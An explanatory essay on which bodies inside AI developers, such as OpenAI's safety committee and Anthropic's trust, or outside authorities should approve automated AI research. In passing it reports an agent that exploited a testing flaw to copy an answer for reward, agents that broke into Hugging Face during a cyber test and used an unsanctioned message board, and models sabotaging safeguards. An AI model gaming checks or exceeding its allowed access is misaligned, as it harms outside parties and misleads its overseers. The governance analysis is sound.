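# Internal safety committees and trusts at AI developers as approvers of automated AI research

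## What automated AI research is and which company bodies could approve it

In automated AI research, AI systems themselves do the work of improving AI models (the ideas, code, experiments and training), with varying degrees of human direction. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both use their current models to help build the next ones. For now, the decision about how far this may go rests mostly with people inside the two companies: executives, groups of expert staff, boards of directors and, at Anthropic, a trust that elects most of the board. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the risks of their most advanced models. An approver is the person or body whose consent a company needs before a given piece of automated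 research goes ahead.

### One experiment, start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants a model to learn mathematics with less training. She gives the task to an agent, an AI model that can run programs and work through many steps unattended. The agent reads the logs of earlier training runs and proposes dropping the problems the model already solves every time and using the saved computing on those it solves about half the time. It writes the code, starts two small training runs, one with the change and one without, fixes a crash overnight and compares the scores. In the morning, the agent claims in a short report that the change achieves the same score with a third less computing. The researcher checks the report, and her team uses the change in training the company's next large model.

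The example is invented, but OpenAI's researchers already delegate every kind of work in it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses six phases of research taken from the research institute Epoch AI (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). Researchers' use of agents grew in all six between January and August 2026, though high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. People at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge the results, as the researcher does in the example. OpenAI calls a system at this stage an "automated research intern", meaning that it carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had one. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could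 set its own research questions and experiment with less supervision.

Recursive self-improvement goes further. It is a loop in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve their own. In its fully autonomous form, AI systems would drive successive generations without people. Lehane wrote on 9 September 2026 that this "is not happening today" and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it can do so safely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay the company published the same month that he strongly expects the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

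OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what safeguards each level requires, defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated research. The early sign would be an agent better than human research scientists, and the late sign would be a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must have tighter security at High, and must halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,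 Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

There may be thousands of changes like the one to the mathematics recipe between High and Critical, and none of them has to look like a decision to begin recursive self-improvement. An approver who waits for such a decision may act too late to make a difference. Approval has to be required for more ordinary decisions, and there are five candidates.

### Five decisions that might need consent

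**Starting a large training run.** A large run uses a great deal of computing power and produces a model whose abilities nobody knows exactly in advance. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of this kind at the frontier. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear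 power.

**Internal deployment** is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for research, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. The agent in the example is an internally deployed model. Lehane reported that OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment test (roughly, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) for Astra, its most advanced model line in the summer of 2026, before wider use inside the company. The 2025 framework already covers agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability.

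**Raising the autonomy or the computing budget of research agents.** A company can give the same model one experiment for an afternoon or a thousand chips for a month without training or releasing anything new. No committee can approve each thing the agent does. Under the monitoring rules that Help Net Security describes, OpenAI's staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. An approver can instead approve limits beforehand, such as how long agents may run unattended, which tools they may use, and how much computing they get.

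An approver that has a say over one model but not over the whole computing budget can redirect research without slowing it much. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI put extra restrictions on Astra. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allotment to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving some of their experiments to models that the restrictions did not cover.

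**Using the agents' results in the next model.** At this step, what one model found shapes its successor. The danger is that the result may not be what the report claims. Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, recounts a case from OpenAI's own investigations. An agent that was supposed to recreate a software package found an unknown flaw in the testing system, used it to reach the original package, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward. A researcher who saw only the score would have counted this as a success. OpenAI's framework also lists, as a subject for further study, models that sabotage safeguards over time, for instance by planting weaknesses in the code.

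**Release** means making a model available to customers or the public. It is the most visible of these decisions and the one that OpenAI's board committee has explicit power to delay.

These decisions can overlap, since agents may be working on the next training run while the last model still awaits release. Even so, a body that controls only release acts after nearly all the other decisions have been made. By the time the improved mathematics model reaches it, an agent has been working inside the company with access to its code, the company has used the computing power, and the change is part of the model. If the body refuses release, the company can still use the model internally for research.

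Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model involved had not been released, Free Press Journal noted. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the internally deployed model appeared to him to have met the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before development continues. A veto over release would not have prevented the break-in, whether or not he was right about the level.

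A release veto does have some influence before release. A company that needs revenue from its next model has reason to avoid a veto, so it may take more care in training. That incentive weakens as automated research makes models valuable for internal use even without a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

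### Boards, committees and trusts

A board of directors oversees a corporation. It chooses and supervises the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Ordinarily, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced its trust in 2023. A board committee is a smaller group of directors to whom the board gives one subject, such as audit or safety. The board decides whether a committee can block company actions or only report back.

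A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure legally protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of safety, but it does not require them to do so. Anthropic has acknowledged that the structure leaves directors directly accountable only to shareholders.

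Anthropic gave that gap as its reason for adding a trust. In a trust, trustees hold property that they must use for someone else's benefit or, in a "purpose trust" like Anthropic's, for a stated aim. Anthropic's trust holds a special share in the company, the Class T share, which lets its holder elect directors but carries no right to profits.

### The bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made it an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Its remit covers the safety of both model development and deployment, but the only stopping power the announcement specifies is the power to delay a release, which the committee shares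 with the full board.

The Safety Advisory Group is a lower-level body within management. Its members are OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, who review the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend what to do. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's executive leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees the decision.

At Anthropic the corresponding executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's policy on catastrophic risks from its models. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to appoint such an officer, and it kept the promise through the later revisions listed in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A substantial rewrite of the policy took effect in February 2026, and by 8 July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had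 reached version 3.4.

Anthropic's board is above the officer and has a safety and risk committee. In 2023 Anthropic expected the board, rather than the trustees, to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to transformative AI.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Through the Class T share, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the company's filing for its share offering. The Trust also advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Since April 2026, it has been able to ask for outside review of the company's published risk reports.

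### Four tests of an approver

The first test is whether a body has power over the right decision. A body passes for a given decision if the work cannot go ahead without its consent. Giving advice or being briefed afterwards is not enough. A body that passes for release may still fail for every earlier decision.

The independence of approvers depends on who can punish them for refusing. If the people who benefit from an approval also appoint the approvers, pay them or can remove them, the approvers have something to lose by refusing, however honest they are.

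An approver also needs enough information about what the agents are doing, and enough expertise and time to understand it. These needs get harder to meet as the work speeds up. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays in its research organization for every day of human work.

The last consideration is how the company acted when caution meant losing months or revenue, because written rules are weak evidence of what a body will do in that situation. A pause that executives ordered is good evidence about the executives, but little evidence about a board committee unless the committee asked for the pause or forced it.

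A body needs to pass all four tests. An uninformed body will tend to approve whatever management proposes, even if it has a veto. Without a veto, even a well-informed body can object to a proposal but can't block it.

### Three positions on who should decide

One view is that the companies' own boards, committees and officers should authorize automated research, because they know the systems best and can act on them at once. The opposite view is that a government or another outside body should authorize it, because a company with so much to gain from going ahead should not make the decision. A middle view is that company bodies should decide under binding standards, with outsiders able to see the models and records and check the decision.

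OpenAI's public statements in the autumn of 2026 mostly favor a middle position. Kumari reports that Pachocki suggested voluntary policies such as the Preparedness Framework and the RSP might have to become mandatory standards, possibly with outside auditors, governments or international bodies involved. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a pilot with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access to its models and records. The evaluators come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

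In its September proposal for international standards, OpenAI wrote that whether to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as quoted by Business Today. But the company does not intend those standards as a system of licensing, compulsory checks before release or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Governments could write the standards into their own law, but unless they also added an approval requirement, approval for a particular training run or a larger budget for research agents would still come from inside the company.

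## The case for letting companies' own bodies decide

The fullest arguments for internal approval come from people who built or run the internal bodies. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, posted on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum in 2023, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explained the design of the Trust, which they had helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published explanations of their structures. All of them discussed models and releases rather than research agents, so their arguments must be extended somewhat to cover automated research.

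The case includes four factual premises that can be tested separately at each company: its internal bodies see things that outsiders don't, they can act within hours, management does what they decide, and their members gain nothing personally from approving the research. The rest of the case is that outside authorities may not be ready for the job, and that waiting for them may mean losing time to foreign rivals.

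### Access to models and research

Anyone who approves a research agent's work may need to see an unreleased model, the logs of its runs and results that the company wants to keep from competitors. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that society has to work with the companies because they understand their models better than anyone else, to the extent that anyone does.

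Company bodies also have rights to this information. Anthropic's trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. At OpenAI, the SSC receives regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter, the SSC's chair, can also observe every meeting of the for-profit company's board and see the information that board gets about AI safety decisions. A regulator would need a statute or a contract to get the same access.

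The premise can be tested by comparing what staff knew during an incident with what the approvers heard. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 reflects poorly on OpenAI in this respect. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, assembled the chronology from public disclosures. OpenAI's agents had been using an unsanctioned message board since 12 May. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on those evaluations. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. It is not publicly known whether the SSC had heard about the earlier failures.

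A defender of internal approval can reply that an outside approver would have relied on the same logs and staff, and would probably have found out even later. That seems right, but it supports the value of employees' access to information more than that of boards' access. A part-time committee mostly learns what management tells it, as an outsider would. If a company gave an outside assessor the same briefings and right to ask questions, the committee would have only a small advantage.

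### Speed

Speed is one argument for internal bodies, though neither company dwells on it when explaining its structure. Agents run overnight and in large numbers. An employee who sees one attacking a server can cut off its computing power at once, and OpenAI already has its 30-minute rule for serious alerts. It's hard to imagine a government office responding as quickly.

Boards can't act that quickly either, since their members have other jobs. They would have to approve limits in advance, which an outside approver could also do. A company may need to stop an agent within minutes, but permission for a month of unattended work on a thousand chips can usually wait a few days. The need for speed is a reason to keep the emergency stop inside the company, but a much weaker reason to keep approval there.

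Defenders can answer that waiting has drawbacks too, especially if an outsider has to clear thousands of small changes. In May 2024, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, described a clear economic advantage in having the best model on the market for longer, but also said that more time for testing gives safety researchers more confidence in a launch (Time, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*). A fast approver therefore helps the company commercially, but may be no safer. In the July incident, for example, OpenAI patched an internal server that agents had crashed on the 4th and resumed cyber evaluations on the 7th.

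### Authority over management

A company's board can give its chief executive an order and dismiss one who ignores it, whereas an outside assessor without legal powers can only warn. At OpenAI, the nonprofit Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It does so through special Class N shares, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, which also describes the Safety and Security Committee's direct power over safety decisions.

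There is some evidence that management obeys the SSC. In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He later testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The testimony is evidence of obedience on releases, but it can't show what would happen if the committee tried to halt a research program, or how much the two delays cost OpenAI.

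A counterexample is OpenAI in November 2023, when its board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity, and two of the directors who had voted against him resigned. The directors had formal authority, but the company depended on employees who could leave and investors who could withhold money.

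Israel told worried investors and clients that a sudden dismissal like the one at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Time that the company's checks and balances made one much harder. Anthropic's board is more like an ordinary board than OpenAI's was, because it answers to shareholders as well as to the Trust. This may well make a sudden dismissal less likely. But Israel's answer was meant for investors, who want to hear that the board won't throw the company into chaos. It didn't address whether management would obey an unpopular order to stop, which is what the public needs to know.

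### A shareholder with votes and no economic interest

The most original part of the case is the theory behind Anthropic's Trust. It starts from externalities, which are benefits or harms, such as pollution, that a transaction causes for people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public can't. Anthropic expected AI to create externalities of unprecedented size, from economic disruption to threats to humanity, and reasoned that ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well as externalities grow.

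Ordinary governance rewards directors for serving shareholders, because shareholders elect them and they are often paid in stock. Public benefit status relaxes their legal duty to shareholders but leaves these incentives in place. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Gadinis gave the example of Musk's offer for Twitter. It was so far above the company's estimated worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police the public square. Public benefit status would have let them weigh other things. But Israel told Time that he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who neglect the mission.

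A director may be free to choose caution and still lose her seat for it. To address this, Anthropic changed who votes on the seat by creating what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

Suppose the board must decide whether to double the computing budget of its research agents, and the safety staff want two more months of tests first. The delay will cost a lot of revenue. Ordinary shareholders bear that loss through the share price, so they have a reason to replace directors who vote for the delay. The trustees lose no money, and their legal duty is to see that the company balances profit against the interests of everyone its conduct affects, so they have a reason to keep cautious directors and remove ones who rush. If the directors know this, their incentives change before the trustees do anything. Anthropic could therefore expect the board to make the important decisions and the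 Trust to influence them.

The Trust's power over the board grew in steps, from one of five directors at first to four of seven by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its financial interest, which Morley and colleagues described as very small in 2023, had fallen to none, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Having no financial stake in the company doesn't by itself make a trustee cautious. The trustees serve the company's own purpose, which includes profit, and a trustee could sincerely believe that moving fast is best for humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic argues in its defense that commercial success and safety mostly support each other, because safety research needs frontier models and frontier models need money.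 The company wanted the Trust to concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure that leaders have incentives to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

Second, others can overrule the disinterested shareholder. NPR reported that dissolving the Trust takes the consent of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. In the same report, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over delaying a model and "neutralize their control rights". Employees hold an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's equity. The Trust's governing agreement also gives legal enforcement rights to interested parties, namely the company and groups of long-standing shareholders, but not to the public.

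The Trust's designers let a supermajority of shareholders change it without its consent, so that someone could correct a terrible mistake by trustees with no stake in the company. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to hold out as an example for others, and argued that something like this is rarely right on the first try. In the 2023 design, the required supermajority rose as the Trust gained power.

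By 2026 the defense relied more on the founders. Their company, the Founder LLC, casts 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Anthropic described them to investors as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Once most of the founders are gone and their special share no longer exists, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which KSL described as a once-popular protection against hostile takeovers. All of this protects the company from outside investors. But each founder holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, so the founders offer commitment to the mission but not disinterest, even though they have pledged to give most of that wealth away.

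The practical test that Sharma (2026) proposed in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* is whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. The company has been public too briefly for anyone to know whether it would pass the test.

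### A nonprofit in control of a business

OpenAI's structure rests on a related theory. A business needs investors, but a nonprofit with a charitable mission can appoint the people who run it. No one owns the nonprofit, so no one can collect its profits. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote as chair of OpenAI's board that this arrangement lets the mission and commercial success advance together.

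OpenAI's rule on safety is stricter than Anthropic's. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. Anthropic's directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain, which had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, still counted this rule and the OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release as substantial improvements on the original proposal.

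But the Foundation, unlike Anthropic's Trust, has a great deal of money at stake. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, it held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. OpenAI said this could make the Foundation the largest single long-term beneficiary of its success. If a safety decision lowers the company's value, the Foundation has less to spend on curing diseases. Defenders can reply that the money goes to charity and that the rule on safety decisions forbids directors from considering it. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of personal greed, but a director who thinks the charity will save many lives may still find it hard to ignore how much money a delay would cost it.

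The same people also hold nearly all the seats on both boards, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance, and it kept Kolter off the for-profit board.

Investor pressure has already tested the theory once. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* said that investors putting up so much capital needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The company later decided to leave the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and holding talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Claims Journal (2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had predicted that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI's internal approver has some of its present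 powers partly because of outside officials, which complicates the case for relying on internal bodies alone.

### Whether outside authorities are ready

Both 2023 accounts of the Trust begin with the lack of laws governing AI companies. Anthropic's founders believed that these companies did not yet face the outside laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies, and the company set out to constrain itself in the meantime. On this view, no one else will make the decisions if company bodies don't.

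Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who voted to fire Altman, drew the opposite conclusion in The Economist in 2024, arguing that governments must take an active role because immense profit incentives would make self-regulation without external oversight unenforceable, however good the intentions. The absence of law is a reason to pass one, and some law now exists. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks its Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote itself and published in May 2026, partly to comply with that statute.

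The defenders' best reply is that AI research might be fully automated before a new agency has its first qualified staff. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees at Anthropic, left for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its SSC in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cited OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and gave his own estimate of several months to several years. He did not think the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion.

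Companies' own oversight bodies can be short of staff too. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had anyone dedicated to helping its part-time directors oversee the company. If the SSC needs to hire experts before it can judge automated research, it has less of a head start over a regulator than it appears to have.

### Competition with foreign rivals

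Some people object to outside approval because foreign rivals would not need it. They see a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, in which an American company waiting for a permit loses ground to a Chinese developer that can carry on. OpenAI invoked the same contest when it announced that its nonprofit would stay in control: "We want to make sure democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI." Amodei wrote in September 2026 that declining to build the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers, though he also said that building it too fast was reckless.

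Neither statement rules out outside approval. Rejecting it also requires assuming that approval would take long enough to matter and that rivals would use the time to get ahead.

The same rivalry also puts pressure on approvers inside the company. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as claiming that the business will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. Directors who believe that will find it very hard to refuse approval. Gadinis credited the agreement between the Trust and the founders with helping to delay Anthropic's Mythos model for several months in 2026, but added that they felt they were "leading the pack" at the time. A requirement that applied to every American developer would at least relieve each one's fear that a domestic rival will take advantage of the delay.

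Opponents of outside approval can point out that it would not bind China. This objection matters more when the American lead is small or the review is long. A company six months ahead would still be ahead after waiting three weeks for a decision, but the same wait could put a company behind if it was level with its rivals.

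## The case for taking the decision out of companies' hands

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board hoping that its structure could be a model for the industry, and left after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman. They concluded in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024) that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They reasoned that if any company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI, where a nonprofit was in charge.

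This account covers one company and comes from two people on the losing side. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected it, as Perrigo reported in *Helen Toner* (2024). But the argument depends only on the undisputed fact that the directors dismissed the chief executive and couldn't make the dismissal last.

The best-known critic of 2026 was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Associated Press' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). But he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that the pressure to win would later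 lead companies to skip oversight steps. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no financial stake in exaggerating the power of its technology.

Two scholars have doubts about Anthropic's Trust. Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press, in a story that La Nación republished, that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and that, if they disagree with the directors, they "may not be able to remove a majority". One of the four seats linked to the Trust also depends on a committee that the founders are likely to control. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly.

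Most of these critics do not go as far as saying that no company body should have the final say. Gadinis thinks society has to work with the companies. Toner and McCauley called for regulation in general, and Toner told Perrigo that she preferred governments to try many approaches and keep what works. The stronger conclusion needs further arguments, and the main one is about who bears the harm when something goes wrong.

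### A conflict of interest in numbers

In an invented example, a company worth $1.5 trillion is considering an automated research project that would earn it $50 billion. There is a 1 percent chance that the project causes $10 trillion in harm to the world, including the company. The expected harm is 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. That is twice what the project would earn, so society should refuse it.

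But the company can't lose more than everything it has, so its expected loss is 1 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. That leaves it $35 billion ahead, and it approves the project. Its directors can accept the 1 percent figure and reach this decision without lying or ignoring the danger.

The company in the example is about the size of Anthropic, which had a market value of $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). With the same sums at stake, society should accept the project only if the chance of disaster is below 0.5 percent, while the company would accept a chance of up to about 3.3 percent. Their interests conflict only between those two figures.

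The result depends heavily on the harm being much larger than the company's worth. If the worst outcome were $1 trillion in damage and the company had to pay all of it, the company and society would both face an expected loss of $10 billion, and both would approve. Paul Christiano expects much worse from automated research because of its speed. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj) reports that he wrote that full automation could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field had made in nearly a decade, and that losing control of the resulting systems could kill most people. Someone who thinks automated research has only the risks of ordinary software has little reason to accept the example.

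It also counts the company's earnings as the only benefit. If customers gained another $60 billion beyond what they paid, the total benefit would be $110 billion and society should approve as well. AI companies predict very large benefits of this kind, including cures for diseases.

On the other side, the company can expect to lose at most $15 billion, and it might lose almost nothing if nobody could trace the harm back to the project.

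Directors have a reason for caution besides money, since they would die in an extinction too. But a director who thinks only of herself and her family leaves out nearly everyone else at risk.

A company can also make the wrong decision without any conflict of interest, and taking away directors' shares wouldn't prevent that. If the directors believed that the chance of disaster was 0.3 percent, they would put the expected harm at $30 billion and approve the project even if they cared only about the public. Kreps worried about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people are convinced that their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about it.

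### Approvers with nothing to gain

An approver who owns no shares and counts everyone's losses would refuse the project in the example. Anthropic's Trust is based on this idea. But owning no shares doesn't give her a reason to refuse, because she personally gains nothing either way. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". They agree with the usual criticism that guardians may do too little, since guardians have no incentive to pursue the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own shares.

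Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee the right to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023. In both cases, guardians with formal power lost to people who controlled the business, but two cases are not much evidence, and a dispute over an ice-cream license is very different from a decision about a training run.

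They therefore prefer Anthropic's design, which gave a supermajority of stockholders a "kill switch" to end the Trust. In an interview for Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fried predicted that the trustees would back down if investors really disliked their plans. That reassures investors but should worry everyone else, because in the invented example investors stand to gain $35 billion by overruling a trustee who is right to refuse. Outside investors can't overrule the trustee alone, though, since they also need the co-founders' consent.

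### Making the company pay

Another remedy is liability, which makes the company pay for the harm it causes. This works well for harms that the company can afford. If a $50 billion project had a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, a fully liable company would expect to pay $100 billion on average and would turn the project down. If the project instead had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be the same, but the company would go bankrupt after paying $1.5 trillion. Its expected loss would be only $15 billion, so it would approve the project.

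A government could require the company to insure the other $8.5 trillion. A fair premium would be $85 billion, which brings the company's total expected cost to the full $100 billion when added to its own expected loss, so it would reject the project. Probably no insurer could cover so much. An insurer would also have to estimate the risk before setting a price, and could stop the project by charging too much or declining to cover it, so it would in effect be an outside approver.

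Actual penalties have been small by comparison. Furlong (2025), in *$1.5 Billion Speed Bump*, pointed out that Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with book authors was less than 1 percent of the company's value at the time. He also noted that Facebook's share price rose after the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion in 2019. Courts might be much harsher after a catastrophe, but a company deciding today has to guess whether they would be.

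### Risk without consent

In a public reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He added that current models were not an extinction threat. Anthropic's employees can resign if they find that risk unacceptable, and investors can decline to buy shares, but everyone else would bear it without having been asked. Coxon wrote that a gamble like this "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat system.

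Amodei compared the choice of pace to driving when he told CNBC on the day of the listing that Anthropic could go at 200 miles an hour, but might hold itself to 90 while it works out how to do that safely. On the consent argument, even if 90 is the right speed, the other people on the road had no say in it. Buying shares wouldn't give them a say either, since public shareholders have "zero voice in how the company is run", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

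This objection applies even if the company calculates the harms and benefits correctly. If the hypothetical project had a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, the expected harm would be $10 billion, and the world as a whole could expect to benefit. But the company would collect the $50 billion, and many of the people at risk might get none of it. They could reasonably refuse to bear the risk, even at good odds.

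The consent argument supports public limits on risk more clearly than it supports having an official approve each training run. People constantly impose small risks on strangers, by driving or by running power stations, and requiring everyone's agreement would stop nearly all activity. Instead, lawmakers decide how much of this risk is acceptable, and voters can replace the lawmakers. National approval of training runs would also leave most of the people at risk without a vote.

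Refusing also harms people who weren't asked. Amodei wrote that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits", and a patient waiting for a cure might well prefer to take the risk. A government can lift a delay later, though too late for some patients, whereas extinction is irreversible.

### Rules that the company can rewrite

An honest and well-informed approver may still let a dangerous project through if the company has changed the rule that would have stopped it. Suppose a company's policy requires research agents to stop work when a model reaches a certain level of capability. As the model gets close, management redefines the level, and the safety committee then applies the new rule correctly. OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their safety policies in 2026. The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that Anthropic's revision is worrying because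 "the reasoning was sound, no one had to lie", and yet a strict commitment disappeared once it became a disadvantage.

Policies have to change as people learn more about the models, and a law with fixed thresholds could go out of date just as quickly. The objection is to a company loosening its own limits alone. Requiring outside consent for changes to the rules would address this, even if the company's committee still made each decision.

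OpenAI already has something like this in its 2025 agreements with two attorneys general. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a share offering, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company try to have its agreement modified. Even then, OpenAI would have to ask the attorneys general for the change.

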